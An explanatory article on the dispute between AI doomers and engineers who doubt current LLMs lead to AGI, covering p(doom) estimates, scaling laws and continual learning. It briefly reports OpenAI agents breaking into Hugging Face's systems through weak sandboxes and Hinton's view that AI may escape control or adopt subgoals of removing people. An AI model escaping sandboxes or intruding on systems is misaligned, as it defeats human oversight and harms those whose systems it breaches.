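# AI doomers, engineers who doubt that current systems lead to AGI, and what their disagreement rests on

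## The two questions in dispute and the main positions on them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. Researchers and executives disagree about two questions. The AGI question is whether the methods behind today's chatbots and coding agents lead to such a system. The doom question is whether AGI would drive humanity extinct or permanently end human control over the future. An answer to one does not settle the other, although people often treat the dispute as a single quarrel between those who fear AI and those who think it overrated. Some prominent figures think AGI is here and harmless, while others think it is several breakthroughs away and likely to be lethal.

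People conflate the two questions partly because believing that current systems will lead to AGI makes the fear of doom more urgent, though it adds just as much urgency to the hope of abundance. Fortune (2025) traced forecasts of both machine-made abundance and human extinction to the belief that AGI will emerge from current machine-learning techniques.

### How engineers build a large language model

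The AGI question is mostly about large language models (LLMs), the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT and Claude. A neural network is a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers start with random weights and train the network on text, which they cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). The network receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The training program then computes a penalty, usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, while a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty.

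Pre-training repeats this step over an enormous body of text. The AI researcher Yann LeCun estimates that a typical LLM trains on about 20 trillion tokens, or some 60 terabytes, according to Kiến Thức's *Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh*. The network learns grammar, facts and arithmetic without anyone writing them in, to the extent that they help it predict text.

After pre-training, a network can continue a document but answers questions only erratically. Developers therefore train it further on examples of well-executed instructions and on people's ratings of its answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this method because software can check the answers. Greg Brockman, the president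 of OpenAI, told an interviewer in remarks reported by R&D World that a better pre-trained model makes fewer mistakes during the later training, which makes everything downstream easier.

When a trained model is put to use, developers let it generate a long stretch of intermediate reasoning before it answers, which takes computing time and often improves accuracy. They also connect it to software that carries out the commands it writes, so that it can run a program, search the web or send an email. An LLM with such tools is called an agent. The model's weights normally stay fixed during use.

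"Current systems" means the whole package, and scaling means enlarging it with more computing power, data and weights while keeping the same basic method. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has argued against the field's reliance on LLMs for years, objects that sequence prediction is only one of the things a mind does. His objection is hard to dispute as a description of pre-training, but current systems also use reinforcement learning, reasoning time and tools. A large part of the AGI question is whether these additions supply enough of what else a mind does.

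### What counts as AGI

Some of the disagreement is about what "AGI" means. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, told Sinha in *75 per cent chance Artificial General Intelligence will not succeed* that AGI means systems that match or exceed human capabilities in every area, including chess, diagnosing diseases and writing legislation. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Financial Express' *NVIDIA boss Jensen Huang proclaims humans have already ‘achieved AGI’*, defines it as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans "at most economically valuable work". This is a much lower standard, since it doesn't require a system to outperform humans at all such work and leaves out tasks nobody pays for.

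Brockman's idea of AGI is looser still. He expects it to do almost any intellectual task a person does at a computer, but to be "jagged", meaning superhuman at many tasks and strangely poor at some easy ones. In 2026 he estimated that progress towards AGI, defined this way, was 70 to 80 per cent complete.

The least demanding test for AGI came from a podcast in March 2026, when the interviewer Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, about an AI that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Huang answered that AGI in this sense had arrived. He also pointed out that Fridman had not required the company to last, and he gave 100,000 such agents no chance of building Nvidia (Jacobs, 2026, *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*). Two people could agree on everything that a given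 model can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI if one uses Fridman's test and the other uses Russell's.

### Doom, p(doom) and the labels

In this debate, "doom" means human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future, caused by AI. A person's p(doom) is the probability they assign to it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that some speakers mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. It lists estimates of 99.99 per cent from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, about 20 per cent from Elon Musk, and 10 to 25 per cent from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, whose estimate is for "a catastrophic outcome".

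Estimates of the risk from AI depend on the period they cover as well as the outcome. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, formerly a lead of alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. Huang responded that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says there is '0% chance' AI destroys the world* ran the exchange under the question "What about by 2031?" The question is fair, because one person could consistently hold both estimates by placing all of the danger in the early 2030s. In 2024 Emad Mostaque, the founder of the image-generation company Stability AI, gave an estimate of 50 per cent without specifying a period.

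There is also a difference between a flat probability and a conditional one. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a collection of such estimates on the website of a book that argues for the danger, includes a reply that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave in 2011. Asked about extinction within a year of something like human-level AI, he said maybe 5 per cent, maybe 50. That is the chance of doom given AGI, and it leaves open how likely AGI is. For any fixed period, and setting aside disasters caused by lesser systems, the two are related by

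p(doom) = P(AGI) × P(doom, given AGI).

Suppose one person thinks AGI has a 25 per cent chance of arriving by some date and a 50 per cent chance of causing doom if it does. Another is certain that AGI will arrive by then and puts the chance of doom at 12.5 per cent. Both have a p(doom) of 12.5 per cent, so nobody could tell from that figure that they disagree about both how likely AGI is and how dangerous it would be. The doom question concerns only the chance of doom if AGI arrives, so people who expect no AGI from current systems can still answer it.

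No one has a method for arriving at these numbers. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies the field, has put the danger at 10 to 20 per cent, but he told CNN that anyone who gives such an estimate is making a wild guess. He still defends giving one, to convey that the risk is serious. In an interview with the Guardian, he argued that you do not get on a bus if somebody says it has a 10 per cent chance of crashing. Infobae's *El ‘padrino de la IA’ advierte sobre el desarrollo de esta tecnología* (2026) reports the remark.

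"Doomer" is slang for someone who thinks doom is likely enough to be a leading concern. It is often a reproach, as when Huang complained in January 2026 that "doomer" narratives had been extremely hurtful to the industry, according to TechRadar's *'Don't be a doomer'*. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* points out that many people given the label prefer to call themselves advocates for AI safety. The label also invites comparison with religious prophecy, which Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* makes explicitly by setting AI doomers beside a list of more than 200 dates on which somebody predicted the end of the world. Those predictions are a good reason to ask anyone with a new one for a mechanism, but they cannot show whether the mechanism would work.

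Two less loaded terms cover the other side. A doubter doubts that current systems lead to AGI, and a risk sceptic thinks doom very unlikely. A person can hold either view without the other, and neither requires believing that AI is safe in the ordinary sense. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) rejects extinction by 2030 as fantasy but says that AI is already doing harm.

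### Four positions

Two yes-or-no questions allow four combinations, and each has a well-known holder.

| | AGI would bring doom | AGI would not bring doom |
|---|---|---|
| **Current systems lead to AGI** | Geoffrey Hinton | Jensen Huang |
| **Current systems do not lead to AGI** | Stuart Russell | Yann LeCun |

Hinton thinks society has perhaps two years to adapt to the new kind of beings that AI companies are making, and that these beings may escape human control. Huang says AGI has arrived and that talk of it ending humanity is "complete nonsense". Russell expects the present push for AGI to fail, but he also expects humanity to lose any conflict with an AGI it could not control. LeCun calls LLMs a dead end on the way to human-like intelligence and does not worry about extinction at all.

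The table makes all four look more definite than they are. Hinton's yes on doom is a maybe, since his estimate of 10 to 20 per cent over the coming decades leaves survival much more likely. Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI* reports that he told the Guardian he is no pessimist and that AI could bring a wonderful future, though he added that people might have been better off never developing it. He is in the doom column because he takes the possibility so seriously. Ma's (2026) *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* reports his view that, even without a malicious user, a system pursuing the goal it was given might adopt subgoals, or intermediate aims, that favour getting rid of people. His yes on AGI is an inference from how little time he thinks is left and from his remark that agents which learn to communicate with each other were science fiction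 a few years ago.

Huang's position on AGI is unclear. He declared its arrival again on 6 September 2026, after OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model, but less than two weeks earlier he had called the milestone senseless on an earnings call and said that AGI already existed for certain tasks. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports both statements. In January he had also said that no researcher has any reasonable ability to build what he called "god AI", a system with a comprehensive grasp of language, molecules, proteins and physics. He might well count as a doubter, then, by Russell's definition of AGI. He has consistently rejected predictions of doom, and Hong (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI*, collects his denials from July to September. Hong also notes that full-speed AI development sells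 Nvidia's chips, and that a turn towards guarding against rogue agents would too.

Russell's answer is "probably no", and he puts the chance that the effort to build AGI fails because of current technical limitations at about 75 per cent. In Hindustan Times' *AGI will improve life, but it still several major breakthroughs away*, he says he never accepted the argument that scaling up LLMs would produce real intelligence. Both interviews date from February 2026, well before GPT-6 Astra. NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy* reports that by 16 September he was saying AI could definitely become an existential threat within years if people make mistakes in developing and governing it. He could say this without having changed his mind, because his earlier estimate leaves about a one in four chance of success, which is the outcome he fears.

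LeCun comes closest to an unqualified no on both questions. On the day of Russell's September interview, he told an audience in Paris that LLMs are "not a viable path" to systems with human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence* (2026). Two weeks later he said that he had "zero concerns" even about OpenAI's agents, which had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July. He blamed badly designed sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to hold such agents, according to Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026). Still, his p(doom) is not quite zero; he has called doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". His no on AGI also applies only to LLMs. His company, AMI Labs, is pursuing AI built on world models, internal models that predict how a situation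 will change, and he presents them as a better route to intelligent machines. The limits of LLMs can explain why he is calm about LLMs, but he needs a separate argument for being calm about the machines he hopes will replace them.

### The statements and the scorecard of 2023

These positions became a public dispute in 2023. In March, OpenAI released GPT-4, and many worried experts signed an open letter asking all AI labs to pause "giant AI experiments" for six months. No lab paused. At the end of May, an overlapping group of academics and executives signed a one-sentence statement that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" (quoted in The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?*). The statement specifies no technology or date, so someone who thought LLMs were a dead end could sign it without contradiction.

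That summer, *The AI Apocalypse* appeared in IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of the engineers' association IEEE. The editors Eliza Strickland and Glenn Zorpette collected public statements by 22 prominent figures from news articles, social media and books. They then used their own judgement to assign each figure a yes, no or maybe on whether LLMs lead to AGI and on whether AGI would bring catastrophe. Views on GPT-4 ranged widely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned of the danger early and insistently, took it as a clear sign that AGI was imminent, while the roboticist Rodney Brooks thought the field was no closer to AGI than it had been 30 years before.

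The Decoder's *22 AI experts and their opinions on LLM to AGI*, which already had the phrase "AI Doomerism" in its headline, counted eight of the 22 as believing that LLMs can lead to AGI and four as believing that AGI could lead to doomsday. Two journalists chose the experts and interpreted their quotations, so the totals don't show what the field as a whole believed then or believes now. Among these 22, at least four of the eight who expected AGI from LLMs were not counted as believing that AGI could lead to doomsday, and the two groups may not have overlapped at all.

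## What it means for current systems to lead to AGI

The editors of IEEE Spectrum sorted their 22 experts partly by whether each thought that LLMs lead to AGI. "Lead to" is a loose phrase, and an expert could sincerely answer yes to one reading of it and no to another. Four readings matter in the debate:

- Pure scaling: predicting text with more computing power, data and weights is enough to produce AGI.
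- The full recipe: current systems are enough if developers keep enlarging everything in them, including reinforcement learning, reasoning time, memory and tools.
- Neural networks: systems with neural networks at their core are enough, given some new ideas.
- Automated research: current systems will do much of the research that produces AGI, whatever AGI turns out to consist of.

Anyone who accepts pure scaling must also accept the full recipe, since adding tools to a text predictor takes nothing away from it, and anyone who accepts the full recipe must accept neural networks. Someone could consistently give pure scaling a 5 per cent chance of being right, the full recipe 30 per cent and neural networks 90 per cent, but not the same numbers in reverse order. Automated research falls outside this order because it concerns who does the research, not what they find.

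An engineer could therefore reject pure scaling and still accept automated research. She might think AGI must keep learning after its training ends, which an LLM with fixed weights does not do, yet expect LLM agents to write the code for ten thousand new designs, test them all and find one that does learn this way. The LLMs would then have produced AGI without becoming AGI themselves. But choosing which experiments are worth running might itself require the general intelligence that she thinks LLMs lack.

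Pure scaling has few defenders left. When LeCun repeated in January 2026 that scaling LLMs would not lead to AGI, Semafor's *AI ‘godfather’ LeCun slights Meta’s superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) called his opinion "more or less consensus". Brockman is closer to the full recipe. He told an interviewer that speech, images and text are "all kind of one model" with small adjustments, according to R&D World. LeCun also rejects the full recipe, but the world models he is working on are neural networks. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves, as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports. This is the automated-research reading, which is compatible with everything LeCun says about LLMs.

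### What scaling laws predict

Pure scaling is appealing because of a pattern that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI described in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights and measured the loss, which is the average penalty a model receives for giving low probability to text it has not trained on. The loss fell along a smooth curve as they added weights, data or computing power. Doubling the number of weights cut the loss by about 5%.

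The curve is a power law, which for computing power C has the form

L = E + k / C^α

where L is the loss, E is a floor that no model can get below, and k and α are constants estimated from experiments. Multiplying C by ten always divides the part of the loss above the floor by the same number. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that α is small in many language-model experiments, so enormous increases in computing power may bring only modest reductions in loss. Kaplan and colleagues put α at 0.050 and left out the floor. On those figures, halving the loss takes 2^20 times the computing power, or about a million times. They added that the trend must level off eventually, because language is partly unpredictable.

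A DeepMind team published a law with a floor in 2022, known as the Chinchilla law after a model the team trained. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed part of the team's data from a published graph and estimated the constants again:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) explains that the first term is the loss of an ideal model, the second is the loss added by having a limited number of weights, and the third is the loss added by limited training data. The law gives the following results for four models, each with ten times the weights and ten times the data of the one before. The last column converts the loss back into the typical probability (a geometric average) that the model gives to the correct next token.

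| Weights | Training tokens | Relative computing power | Predicted loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1 | 2.53 | 8.0% |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 100 | 2.13 | 11.9% |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 10,000 | 1.96 | 14.2% |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1,000,000 | 1.88 | 15.3% |

Each step takes a hundred times as much computing power as the last, and the reduction in loss shrinks from 0.40 to 0.18 to 0.08. But each step removes the same share, about 56 per cent, of the avoidable loss that remained. Doubters can therefore read the table as progress running out, while enthusiasts can read it as steady progress.

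The last two rows are extrapolations, since the largest models in the experiments had a little over 16 billion weights. The original constants were also inaccurate. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the DeepMind team's fitting program had stopped too early. The resulting fit recommended about 70 training tokens per weight, while the team's other methods and the corrected fit both point to about 20. The scaling law fits past experiments well, but it has no accepted theoretical explanation. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) says the reason that loss follows a power law at all "remains unclear".

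### Why a lower loss does not say which abilities will appear

Scaling laws predict only a model's loss, which measures how badly it guesses text, while users care about what the model can do. Kaplan and colleagues said in 2020 that it remained to be seen whether improvements in loss would carry over to useful tasks. They also warned that smooth progress in the loss might hide sudden changes in ability.

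In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks on which an earlier team had tested models of various sizes. Performance on only 18 of them, or 39 per cent, improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the other 28 it got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated or showed no trend. The way a task was tested also mattered. Results on one set of common-sense questions followed a clean trend in one study and an erratic one in another, and the two studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Lourie and colleagues drew on only two projects, and they think better measurement methods might overcome some of these problems.

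The loss is still informative. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models trained on the same data to the same loss end up with the same abilities, even when those abilities are hard to predict. So an engineer who knows that the next model's loss will fall to 1.9 has good reason to expect a better model, but may not know what it will be better at.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that training after pre-training can substantially change a model's results on tasks, even when the computing power spent on pre-training stays the same. The laws above leave out this later training, so whether they hold or break down would not settle whether the full recipe leads to AGI.

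### The scaling hypothesis and the early case against it

Any argument from scaling laws to AGI has to include the claim that predicting text well enough requires general intelligence. The best-known version is *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, prompted by OpenAI's release of GPT-3 in May 2020. The hypothesis is that intelligence is "'just' simple neural units & learning algorithms applied to diverse experiences" at a very large scale.

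According to Gwern, a model in training first learns which letters are common, then spelling, then which words tend to occur together. Its remaining errors involve things like whether ice cream melts in a freezer or whether a character who died ten sentences ago can speak. These errors barely affect the loss. Gwern calculates that a model which always picks correctly between "he" and "she" would beat one that guesses at random by less than 0.02 bits per character, although no human reader would miss the difference. He estimates that people predict text with an error of about 0.7 bits per character. He argues that "nothing less than true understanding will suffice for ideal prediction", so a model that predicted text as well as people do would have to understand what they understand.

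He had doubts about this argument himself. He thought training might require more text than exists, or that the model might keep absorbing facts without learning to reason. GPT-3 persuaded him because it could learn new tasks from a few examples, an ability nobody had designed into it. He admitted that he knew of no one who could predict what the next reduction in loss would bring.

Gwern also distinguished a strong scaling hypothesis, on which ever larger networks will develop ever more sophisticated behaviour by themselves, from a weak one that he attributed to DeepMind, on which researchers must first find the right algorithms for each part of a mind and can then scale those up. The weak version is close to the neural-network reading. Even Gwern did not expect AGI from text alone. He called GPT "not the whole picture, but a big part", and imagined a much larger model, trained on video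 and robotics data as well as text, at the centre of an agent that learns and plans. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, in 2022, he judged that the hypothesis was holding up and recalled that many people had dismissed GPT-3 as a disappointment.

An early reply, *larger language models may disappoint you*, accepts that perfect text prediction would take intelligence but denies that we can infer much from this about the next affordable model. According to the essay, enthusiasts' only evidence that one more upgrade would bring a meaningful gain was that GPT-3 was smarter than GPT-2. This was a good objection at the time. Several upgrades have followed, but developers also added reinforcement learning, reasoning time and tools, so the later results are much better evidence for combining these methods with scaling than for scaling alone.

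Marcus had been making a broader case since at least 2018. MIT Technology Review's *The case against deep learning hype* (2018) reports that he listed ten hurdles for deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, including its need for large amounts of data and its failure to generalise. In March 2022 he published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", whose central paragraphs he reprinted in Fortune (2025). He argued in it that predicting words is not the same as "the kind of deep comprehension true AI would require", and that scaling laws are mere observations that might stop holding. The second point is right, because no theory explains why they hold. The first contradicts Gwern's argument, and the scaling laws can't be used to settle that disagreement because they measure only the prediction of words.

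### Hard cases

Suppose an LLM writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a separate program checks every line, and the LLM tries again if the check fails. Going by *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus would not call this a success for scaling. He classes Google DeepMind's mathematics systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry as neurosymbolic, meaning that they combine neural networks with symbolic AI, the older tradition of programs that follow explicit rules. A defender of the full recipe would count the same system as a success, since the recipe includes tools. The two sides could make progress by asking how much each part contributes. For example, they could switch off the checker, which can reject an incorrect proof but cannot write a correct one, and count how many of the LLM's first attempts are correct.

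People have the same argument about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Marcus (2026) counted 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code around its LLM and called the system "categorically *not* a victory for pure LLMs". He is right about pure LLMs, but compilers and search programs are decades old, and they did not start writing software on request until engineers attached an LLM to them.

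An agent with an external memory is harder to classify. It saves notes in files, reads them weeks later and does better as a result, although its weights have not changed. A defender of the full recipe can say that the system has learned. A doubter whose complaint is that LLMs stop learning after training can say that it is only consulting its notes. Marcus could credit the file system, by the reasoning he applies to code. To settle the matter, all three would have to agree on whether a change in the files counts as a change in the system.

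In another case, LLMs largely design a new architecture (the plan by which a network's parts connect), and it turns out to be AGI. LeCun would have been right that LLMs were a dead end, and Wang would have been right that current models would automate the research. They might still disagree about whether LLMs "largely" designed it if human engineers had chosen the problem and LLMs had run the experiments.

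A bet that "LLMs will lead to AGI by 2035" could end with AGI built and both parties claiming to have won. To avoid this, they would have to agree now on which components the system may contain, whether a new architecture is allowed, how much of the design work LLMs must have done and which definition of AGI applies. Such terms are hard to set years ahead. For example, someone drafting the bet in 2022 would probably not have thought to include a clause about coding agents.

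### How the doubters' claim has moved

"Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" reads like a forecast that progress was about to slow. Marcus has since described the essay in several ways. In *Two years later* (2024), he wrote that scaling had "undeniably helped" but had solved none of the problems he had raised. In early 2025 he conceded that he had not anticipated how well a system like OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, might work, but he took credit for predicting the slowing of "pure LLMs". The same year he told Communications of the ACM that the essay had been about why scaling would not lead to AGI. By 2026 he was presenting tool use and Claude Code as vindication, because he had said all along that deep learning would need symbolic supplements.

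He has consistently proposed the same remedy, but he has narrowed his claim about what is hitting a wall from deep learning in general to pure LLMs. The narrower claim is difficult to check against products because the leading developers no longer sell a pure text predictor. The doubters have largely won the argument about pure scaling. But many people took the wall to mean that AI would soon stop improving much, and that did not happen.

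*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) starts from AI's recent record. It cites measurements by the research organisation METR of the length of software tasks that AI can complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes skilled people. That length has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. Williams also cites the year's mathematical proofs by AI and a 2022 tournament in which forecasters with strong records gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that standard in July 2025. This record is evidence that AI systems as a whole have not hit a wall, but it cannot show how much of the gain came from pre-training.

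Williams, writing on 22 November 2026, describes what he calls the superintelligence perspective. On this view, AI will automate most AI research within a few years, the resulting feedback loop will quickly produce systems far beyond the most capable people, and these systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. He doubts this, but wants his doubt to be "responsible". By his standard, a responsible sceptic does not call current systems fancy autocomplete, deny abilities they have or are clearly about to have, confidently predict that progress will stall, or assume that the human mind has some mysterious mechanism no machine could reproduce. One reason for his doubt is that extraordinary events are rare, so a forecast of the fastest transformation in history needs extraordinary evidence.

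He thinks the best sceptical arguments show, at most, that the feedback loop will be slower, superintelligence patchier and less powerful, and the transformation more gradual than its proponents expect. They do not show that AI is heading for a different outcome. He also thinks that none of these arguments is decisive, and that collective decisions should therefore allow for the possibility that the sceptics are wrong. Much of the AI Futures Project's *AI as profoundly abnormal technology* is also about pace. It disputes that there are strict speed limits to AI progress and that advanced AI would be slow to spread.

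People who agree on the direction of AI can still disagree about timing and policy. Someone who expects AI to automate AI research in fifty years agrees with Wang about the direction but would see no reason to rush through emergency laws. The argument has also shifted from 2020, when it was mostly about pure scaling, and the superintelligence perspective now depends on automated research. A doubter could therefore accept Williams's description of where AI is going without retracting anything they had said about text prediction.

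Williams includes the psychologist Steven Pinker among the responsible sceptics, but Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, accuses him of having found further gains in intelligence implausible at each generation of GPT since 2019. Pinker argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that can be extrapolated from animals to people to superintelligence, because any mechanism is good at some problems and bad at others. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that the series will eventually pass human beings. The comparison with GPT-3 is hard to deny, but the claim that the series will pass human beings needs more support. A quantity can improve forever without passing a particular point. For example, the loss in the Chinchilla law keeps falling but never gets below 1.82.

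Some doubters still dispute whether current systems lead to AGI, not just how fast. LeCun told AFP in early 2025 that making LLMs bigger would not be enough to reach human-level AI, and he held the same position a year later. Barfield, in *Firms and researchers at odds over superhuman AI*, quotes the remark alongside a survey in which most AI researchers gave a similar answer about "scaling up current approaches", a phrase that could mean either pure scaling or the full recipe. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, still argue against the idea that scaling is all you need, and see combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning as the most promising path. In September 2026, Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* granted that the best models are impressively good at writing, coding and mathematics, but maintained that they still fail at consistent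 reasoning, long-term planning and factual consistency, and don't perform reliably outside their training data.

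## Learning from experience and from the physical world

LLMs lack continual learning, the ability to acquire lasting new skills from experience after training has ended. A person who starts a new job keeps getting better at it for months, but an LLM starts every session with the weights it had when its training ended, so it loses whatever a user taught it in an earlier session unless somebody supplies it again. Doubters also complain that LLMs have poor sample efficiency, since they need far more data than a person to acquire a skill. LeCun also objects that text is a poor source for learning about the physical world.

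### Weights and context

An LLM can draw on information in its weights, which stay fixed after training, and in its context. The context is the text the model is working on, including the user's messages, any documents and its own earlier output. For each token in the context, the model stores intermediate results in what is called the KV cache and uses them when it chooses later tokens. These results do not alter the weights, so the next session starts without them.

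In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared how much information per token Meta's Llama 3 holds in its weights and in its cache, using the version with 70 billion weights. It was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its weights have room for only 0.07 bits per training token. The cache grows by 320 kilobytes per token of context, about 35 million times as much. His guest, Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years and later led AI at Tesla, likened the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and the context to working memory. He said an LLM's answer to a question about a book will be roughly right, but much better if the chapter is pasted in.

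Models can also pick up new tasks from their context, the ability that impressed Gwern in GPT-3. This in-context learning is the first reply to the claim that LLMs cannot learn after training. Patel (2025) found it useful when he wrote essays with an LLM. Its first few paragraphs were bad, but it began making good suggestions after he rewrote them and showed it his versions. He had to start again when the session ended.

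### Why further training can erase earlier skills

The obvious remedy is to keep training the weights on whatever happens in use. A very small network shows what can go wrong. Suppose it has two weights, both equal to 1, and computes

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose a network multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results. Both weights start at 1, so it already has skill A, which is to answer 2 when both inputs are 1. Engineers then train it only on skill B, which is to answer 0 when the inputs are 1 and 0. Because the second input is 0, the second weight doesn't affect the error, and training lowers only the first weight, to 0. The network now gets B right but answers 1 instead of 2 on A. Training on A and B together would have produced weights of 0 and 2, which handle both skills.

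Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes it as sudden, complete, and as inevitable in modern LLMs as in the toy networks where researchers first noticed it more than 35 years ago. According to the article, people avoid it because the hippocampus stores new memories quickly in patterns that barely overlap, while the neocortex changes its connections slowly.

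Further training does not inevitably make a model forget what it learned before. Karpathy told Patel that he was surprised by InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions. A little further training on conversations turned a text predictor into an assistant, and it kept what it had learned in pre-training. Developers can also limit forgetting by mixing old examples in with the new ones, but they would have to store the old data and process it again for every firm or user whose habits the model was supposed to learn. Karpathy suggests a less demanding arrangement in which each person gets a small set of adjustable weights and the rest of the network stays fixed.

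### Sutton: text gives a learner no goal

Richard Sutton received the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for helping to found reinforcement learning. He thinks LLMs learn from the wrong kind of data. Text shows them what a person did in a situation, whereas an animal learns all its life by acting, seeing what happens and feeling pleasure or pain.

In *Richard Sutton* (2025), Patel gave Sutton the usual reply that imitating text gives a model a good starting point, from which developers can train it on experience. Sutton disagreed, arguing that to learn during ordinary life, a system needs a way to tell good actions from bad ones, which requires a goal. Predicting the next token is not a goal in his sense, because the prediction changes nothing in the world. Without a goal, he argued, there is no right thing to say, so imitating text cannot give the model a head start.

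Patel pointed out that an AI system had just won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and seemed to have the goal of getting problems right. Sutton granted this for mathematics, where a system can compute the consequences of its assumptions, whereas the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be observed. This concession weakens his argument against current systems, because developers also train them by reinforcement learning on programming, where a computer runs the model's code and the result depends on what the code does. The complaint about goals applies fully only to pre-training.

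Sutton has a second argument, which this reply does not address. He says the world is too big for anyone to teach an agent everything in advance, and he calls this the big world hypothesis. A new employee, for example, becomes useful by learning how a particular client and particular colleagues behave, which no training set could have contained. The same difficulty arises for any system whose weights are frozen, whether it was trained on text or with rewards.

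Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* observed that, over 70 years of AI research, general methods that could use more computing power had beaten methods that relied on human knowledge. People often cite the essay in favour of scaling LLMs. Sutton told Patel that LLMs are partly an example of the lesson, because they use vast computing power, but that they also rely on a great deal of human knowledge, an approach that usually loses. He admitted that researchers could in principle start with an LLM and add learning from experience, but said that in practice people who start from human knowledge struggle to move away from it. His best example is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned from its own games instead of human ones and was stronger than its predecessor. However, most jobs lack the exact rules and clear winner of a board game.

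In 2026 Sutton was building an alternative at Oak Lab, which he founded with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a podcast interview on the venture-capital firm's website, he puts LLMs at roughly a quarter of intelligence. He also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop, which keeps resetting a few little-used units in the network to random values so the network can keep learning. The founders' goal, which they announced in the friendly setting of an investor's podcast, is a mind with a trillion weights that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.

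### Karpathy: the missing parts

Karpathy disagrees with Sutton about how animals get their abilities. A zebra runs within minutes of birth, which it cannot have learned by trial and error. Evolution built the ability in. Engineers can't rerun evolution, so Karpathy regards pre-training on text as a crude but practical substitute, and he thinks it has to come before learning by trial and error. At OpenAI, he worked on agents that used a keyboard and mouse before good language models existed, and he now says the attempt was far too early. The agents clicked at random and almost never earned a reward, so they had almost nothing to learn from.

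Among the things he says LLMs still lack is an equivalent of sleep. He suggests that people build up something like a context window during the day, and that during sleep the brain distils part of it into lasting changes.

Developers could try to make a model learn from experience by having it write reflections on the day's work and then training it on them. Karpathy objects that a model's outputs are much less varied than they look. ChatGPT, he said, has only about three jokes. A single reflection on a chapter may look excellent, but ten of them will be nearly the same, and a model that trains on too much of its own output gets worse.

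Karpathy is equally critical of reinforcement learning, which he calls terrible, though better than what came before. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a mathematical problem and three reach the right answer. Training then makes every step of those three attempts more likely, including the mistaken ones. Karpathy compares this to sucking supervision through a straw, because an attempt may run to thousands of tokens but training uses only whether the final answer was right, which is at most one bit of information.

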